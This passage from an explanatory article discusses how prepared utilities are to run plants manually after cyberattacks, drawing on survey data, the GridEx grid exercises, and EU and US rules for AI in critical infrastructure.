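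The two sets of answers may not conflict, because losing the office network is less serious than losing SCADA, and "temporarily" could mean six hours. The practitioners' uncertainty is more worrying than the difference between the groups. Someone who has recently run a plant by hand for two days should know whether it is possible, so many of the 40% have probably never seen it tried at their plant.

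Other survey answers support this. Only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. According to the leaders surveyed, office IT security staff must attend 83% of exercises, but plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to operate the equipment on site, must attend only 58%.

Staff shortages could make manual operation even harder. In the main survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. If those people are also the last who remember how the plant ran before automation, installing more AI could worsen the problem, as CISA and its partners warn.

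Among organisations that test at least annually and include control systems fully in their continuity plans, 46% expected to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are respondents' own estimates, and better-funded companies may both test more and recover faster. Hinton also cites research by the data-security company Cohesity, which found that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

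A 2023 SANS survey found that 56% of organisations had an exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. Comparing this with the 15% in 2026 would be misleading, because a plan to run at half capacity for an afternoon would count in the 2023 survey but would not make a plant fully capable of lasting 48 hours.

With 696 respondents, chance would usually move the 15% figure by less than three percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether people who answer security surveys are typical of the industry. Seven vendors sponsored the survey. Several of them sell monitoring for industrial networks, so they have an interest in another of its results, that organisations detected only 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in the previous two years. The town's tank overflows in two hours, so detection within 24 hours could still come too late.

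Some critical systems belong to outside suppliers, which makes a manual fallback harder to arrange. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) attributes weeks of flight cancellations and delays to the failure of Collins Aerospace's software in 2025. It recommends rapid recovery or manual alternatives for critical systems that other companies run. Waterfall sells industrial security equipment, but a manual alternative doesn't require buying any.

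The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) makes a political case for such preparation. The coalition is an industry body founded by companies that sell security for industrial systems. After four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity, it made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. They cover basic security, the use of AI to defend plants, and resilience during disruption.

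Its members would profit from more spending on the first two, so its support for them is weak evidence that they are the best use of a utility's money. Roundtables can identify problems that participants agree on, but they can't measure how many plants have them. The call for resilience is more credible because it is consistent with the SANS answers on manual operation, although security companies also sponsored that survey.

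### What grid exercises test

GridEx is a large exercise in which North American utilities and governments practise responding to cyber and physical attacks. NERC, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, runs it with the industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC. In the distributed part, each organisation takes part from its own premises. Executives discuss a scenario in a tabletop session. The eighth exercise took place in November 2025, and the American Public Power Association reports that NERC published the lessons from it on 2 March 2026.

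The scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*. Many of the lessons concerned communication. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reports that NERC recommended that military sites and the electricity industry develop a shared understanding of what those sites need from the grid. NERC also wanted better communication between the industry's national coordinating council and reliability coordinators, who oversee the grid across large regions.

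The previous exercise, in 2023, led to a recommendation more relevant to false data. Industrial Cyber's *E-ISAC releases report on GridEx VII exercise* describes a call for more resilient ways for control centres to exchange measurements. A backup link delivers readings when the main link fails, but if both links draw on the same falsified meter, they will deliver the same false value.

An exercise could measure how well operators recognise deception, which these recommendations do not. It could give some control rooms an unannounced false reading, then record how long staff took to request outside evidence and whether they did so before taking an irreversible action. Other control rooms should receive an ordinary fault, so that staff who always suspect an attack don't score best. The training trials with grid operators and air traffic controllers show why the exercise also needs a comparison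 group that only practises.

Small utilities can start more easily with GridEx-in-a-Box, a scaled-down version of GridEx. MRO, a regional body that oversees grid reliability in central North America, describes it as having two short scenarios, one physical and one cyber, with ready-made events from which a utility can choose. This choice saves effort, but a utility could leave out every event that tests whether its screens show accurate information.

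### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act will turn some of this advice into law. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage the risks, keep technical documentation, enable logging and human oversight, and protect against poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors. Utilities that use the systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

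These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Whether a model is covered will depend on its purpose. The Act's 2024 recitals, which explain how to read it, exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the definition of safety components. A detector that only looks for intruders would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even if operators relied on it to expose false readings. A model that stops a pump when the pressure becomes dangerous would probably be covered. The NIS2 directive, another EU law, already requires many energy, water and transport companies to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they use AI.

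The United States appears to have no binding federal rule specifically for AI in grid or water operations. NERC's mandatory security standards apply to the computers that control the high-voltage grid, including any that run AI. One standard, CIP-012, requires companies to protect real-time data sent between control centres against unauthorised changes. It doesn't cover the link from a substation's meters to the control centre, where an attacker could inject the false readings described in the 2009 theorem.

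Montana has gone further than the federal government. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires organisations that use AI to control critical infrastructure to develop a risk-management policy. However, a written policy is a much weaker safeguard than a tested physical device such as a float switch.

Federal rules for water are looser than those for the grid. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their equipment, including computers, and to prepare emergency plans. In 2023, the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to regular inspections of water systems, but withdrew the requirement after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Braham, the Minnesota town whose pump stopped during the July 2026 attacks, is too small for the 2018 law to apply.
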